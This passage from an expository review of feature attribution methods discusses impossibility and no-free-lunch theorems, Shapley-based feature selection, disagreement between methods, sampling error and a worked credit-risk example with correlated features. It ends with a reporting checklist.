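In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a negative result about such predictions for methods that satisfy local accuracy and a narrow form of linearity. This linearity condition requires that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were explained alone. Integrated Gradients qualifies, as do Shapley, fixed-order, asymmetric and Owen values computed with a single baseline or marginal coalition values. Conditional Shapley values don't qualify when features are correlated, because they can credit a feature that the model ignores.

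The task is to use a feature's attribution to infer how the output changes as the feature moves within some distance of its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common uses. One is recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. The other is detecting spurious features, such as an X-ray watermark that shouldn't affect a diagnosis.

The models x and 3x − 2x² both output 1 at an input of 1 and 0 at a baseline of 0, so every locally accurate method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Yet raising the feature to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.88, so an applicant can't tell from the attribution whether to raise or lower the feature.

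The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes its outputs further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have the same attribution, so any test that uses only the attribution does no better than random guessing in the worst case. For example, a test that recognizes every increasing model with a probability of at least 0.8 will recognize some decreasing models with a probability of at most 0.2.

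The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no features. It also assumes that some reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include ones whose slope changes away from the input. Neural networks with ReLU units usually meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the direction of an effect. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions for trained models mislead.

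Giving up local accuracy does not avoid the problem, because the proof needs only models that depend on one feature, and in those models leave-one-out and Banzhaf values equal the Shapley value. The derivative at the input does better, but only for very small changes to the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. The printed statement lacks a condition on the average of the reference data. If that average is 0, n is 2 and the mean of x² is 0.75, the signs differ about 31% of the time. But with a single reference value of 0.9, which also meets the printed conditions, they differ less than 1% of the time.

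The experiments are better evidence of how the methods perform in practice. They covered five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each dataset and 20 test examples per network. Bilodeau and colleagues found the true answer by varying one feature by up to 10% of its range and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test, both for recourse and for spurious features. Derivatives, SmoothGrad (which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the input) and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

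Someone who wants to know what happens when one feature changes should change it and run the model. The check that supplied the true answers took only 20 model outputs per feature, while the SHAP estimates for the tabular data used 500 subsets of features and 100 reference examples. Larger searches need more outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether small changes to any of ten pixels can move an output by more than 1%, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

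The theorem doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, though Sarpong and Commey read it that way. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on many models, including the pair above, where both are uninformative.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 by You and colleagues, by Oh, and by Li, Yu and Low also found that having these properties doesn't always make a method suitable for a particular use, such as ranking features. Each paper used its own test, so the results don't identify a best method overall.

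### No explanation fits everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) help explain why the test matters by showing, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple model to the original one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error.

Their "no free lunch" theorem states that an explanation that fits well on one set of inputs must fit badly on another, unless the original model is simple enough for that type of explanation to match. The error on the other set is at least the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of that type could achieve over all inputs. This is because the chosen explanation is one of that type, so its worst-case error can't be lower than the smallest one.

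For the example model with features of 0 or 1, the smallest maximum error an additive explanation can have over the eight inputs is 4/3. The explanation with a constant of −4/3 and attributions of 10/3, 7/3 and 1/3 achieves this. The Shapley explanation is off by 3 at (0,1,1), and leave-one-out with a constant of −8 is off by 8 when all three features are missing.

Han and colleagues compared attribution methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change indicating a better ranking. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, derivatives and SmoothGrad did best. A method can therefore score well on a benchmark just because the benchmark alters inputs in the same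 way the method does.

One recommendation is to use methods that recover the original model exactly when it is simple. For continuous features this favours derivatives, because a linear model's derivatives are its weights, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the input. But this matters only if one wants the slope rather than the feature's contribution. For the model 2·x at x = 5 with a baseline of 0, a slope of 2 and a contribution of 10 are both correct.

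### Selecting features

A feature with a high attribution isn't always worth keeping. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) consider a common procedure that computes Shapley values and keeps the highest-ranking features. In this procedure, the value of a set of features is how well a model performs with only those features.

In the taxi example, any set with feature 3 is worth 10, a set with feature 2 but not 3 is worth 7, and feature 1 alone is worth 3. The Shapley values are (1, 3, 6), so features 1 and 2 together get 4 units, although neither adds anything once feature 3 is present.

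The procedure does worse in their second example. Feature 1 is worth nothing alone, features 2 and 3 are worth 7 either alone or together, and adding feature 1 to any set that contains one of them brings the value to 10. The Shapley values are (2, 4, 4). Keeping the two features with the highest Shapley values gives 7, while keeping feature 1 and either of the others gives 10.

Leave-one-out does better on both examples. It gives (0, 0, 3) in the taxi example and (3, 0, 0) in the second, so it finds the essential feature each time. But the two zeros in the second example don't mean that features 2 and 3 can both be dropped, since feature 1 alone has a value of zero. Since feature selection means choosing a set, the safest course is to compare the performance of whole sets. Fryer and colleagues point out that an exact Shapley calculation has already evaluated every set, so one can pick the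 best.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners often have several explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign, and 24 thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

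Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several predictions. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when both scored large patches, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001. Because the correlations vary so widely, readers can infer little about any particular pair from the median of below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey quote from this study.

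In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to trust. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and the derivative times the input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about whether the explanation matched intuition. Of the 14 people who encountered disagreements at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. A theorem that appears to rule out the alternatives can strongly influence such choices.

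Two methods can disagree harmlessly if one measures a slope and the other a contribution, since these are different quantities. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output over the same features, then comparing their baselines and coalition values, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only disagreement that remains after these steps is real.

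*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another remedy: training models so that the methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be inaccurate. On the example model, leave-one-out and the derivative times the input give identical attributions, which add up to the wrong total.

### What the properties still rule out

Defenders of the properties can accept all of this evidence and still argue that the properties exclude some arbitrary behaviour, even if they don't guarantee that an explanation is useful. Sarpong and Commey argue that a property such as local accuracy is proved for a method, so it holds on every dataset, while a benchmark result may not carry over to the next one. They cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the method ranked highest by one measure of faithfulness was often ranked lowest by another.

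The reply is strong. A patient's cough shouldn't get less credit because a decision tree tests it earlier, and we don't need a benchmark to see why. Consistency rules out that behaviour, and the experiments on recourse give no reason to allow it.

But the reply supports using the properties only to rule out methods. Six rows of the table satisfy both local accuracy and consistency, including (8, −3, 1), which no one would want to use. Whether a method passes also depends on the coalition values. It therefore makes sense to follow the order that Il Idrissi and colleagues propose, choosing first the quantity to explain, then the coalition values, and then the rule for dividing the total. The resulting method should then be tested on its intended use.

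### Sampling error

Exact Shapley values often take too much computation, and an estimate may lose their guarantees. Raising the example model's last coefficient from 3 to 6 raises feature 2's Shapley value from 2 to 3. If an analyst estimates each value by averaging over ten random orders and draws new orders for the changed model, feature 2's estimate falls in about one comparison in five, even though none of its marginal contributions fell.

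Using the same sampled orders for both models fixes this. The sample then acts as fixed weights on the orders, so the estimates are random-order values and satisfy local accuracy and consistency exactly. However, they lose symmetry, because the sample will usually favour some features over others.

Reusing the sample doesn't guarantee consistency for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression. In an extreme case, the sample contains only the masks {1} and {2}. The regression then matches v(1) and v(2) exactly and assigns the rest of the total to feature 3. It returns (0, 0, 1) for the model x1·x2 with an unused third feature, and (0, 0, 0) for a model that always outputs 0. Feature 3's marginal contributions are zero in both models, so the estimate violates consistency despite the correct total. More masks shrink the error, but checking the total doesn't show how much error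 remains.

The reference data are another source of error. As an example of good reporting, Sarpong and Commey describe a tree model for credit risk with 1,000 reference samples and state that the computation is exact, with no sampling error. It is exact for those samples, but a different draw from the training data would give slightly different attributions.

### A credit model with correlated features

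Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from whether they have a low income and whether they have a high ratio of debt to income. It outputs 2% if neither is true, 4% for low income alone, 6% for a high ratio alone, and 12% for both. Among past borrowers, 40% had both, 40% had neither, 10% had only a low income, and 10% had only a high ratio. The average prediction is 6.6%, so the prediction for an applicant with both is 5.4 percentage points above average. Income comes before the ratio in the causal order because it is used to calculate the ratio.

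| Method | Low income | High debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Conditional values, income first | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Marginal values, income first | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Every row adds up to 5.4, and every row is consistent for its own coalition values. The right choice depends on who is asking.

A model validator who wants to know how the formula uses its inputs should choose marginal Shapley values. The model receives both inputs at once, so their causal order doesn't matter for this question, and a feature the formula ignored would get zero. Sarpong and Commey also recommend marginal values as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of conditional values when the features are structurally related, as they are here.

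An analyst who wants to know how much of the extra risk comes from income, directly or indirectly, should choose conditional values with income first. Income then gets 3.8 points, including its effect through the debt ratio. This order works only with conditional values. With marginal values, putting income first lowers its attribution from 2.2 to 1.4, because the ratio comes last and gets the whole interaction.

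Using a causal order also keeps a duplicated feature from changing the other features' attributions. If the bank adds a second column that always equals the debt ratio, income's conditional Shapley value falls from 2.5 to about 2.07 and the two copies get about 1.67 each, according to the formulas that Kumar and colleagues give for this case. With the order income, ratio, copy, income and the ratio keep their values of 3.8 and 1.6, and the copy gets 0. Kumar and colleagues still consider the need for causal knowledge a significant limitation, because the attributions depend on how much the analyst knows. If the bank isn't sure of the order, it should report the results for each plausible one.

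The applicant needs none of these rows, because two runs of the model are enough. Lowering the debt ratio alone would cut the predicted risk from 12% to 4%, and raising income alone would cut it to 6%. Subtracting the ratio's marginal Shapley value from 12% would give 8.8% instead of 4%. In practice, a higher income would also lower the ratio, so the bank should run that combination too. These runs show what the model would predict, not whether the applicant would repay.

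### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 checklist has ten items. For a credit model like this one, a report should state:

- the version of the model and the output explained, since attributions that add up in log-odds don't add up in probabilities;
- the list of features, including any groups and near-copies;
- the baseline or reference data, with the number of examples;
- how the method fills in absent features;
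- any order or weights on the orders, and the reason for them;
- which properties hold, and for which coalition values;
- the number of samples, the random seed and an estimate of the error;
- whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomized, as they should;
- the result of at least one test of faithfulness and one of stability;
- known weaknesses, such as the correlation between income and the debt ratio.

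A report that compares two versions of a model should also state which of these settings stayed the same.
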